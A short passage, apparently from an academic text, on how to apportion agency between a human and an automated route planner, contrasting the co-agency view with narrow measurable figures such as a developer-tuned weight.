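Some researchers would reject dividing agency between the human and the planner. Kropp and Renner, who write about automated healthcare in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, treat agency as emerging from the interactions among people, machines and organizations. If they are right, asking how much of the agency is the planner's may be like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. We can still swap the planner and measure how the team's objective changes, just as we can change the width and measure how the area changes.

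A percentage does make sense for a narrower question, provided the study states what it is comparing. For the commission case, a study could report that the planner used a weight of 20 euros per minute where Ana had given none, that 30% of users kept R after seeing Q and P, and that the weight fell to 8 when the developer removed the tuning. Readers interested in endorsement can use the second figure, and those interested in the developer's influence can use the third.
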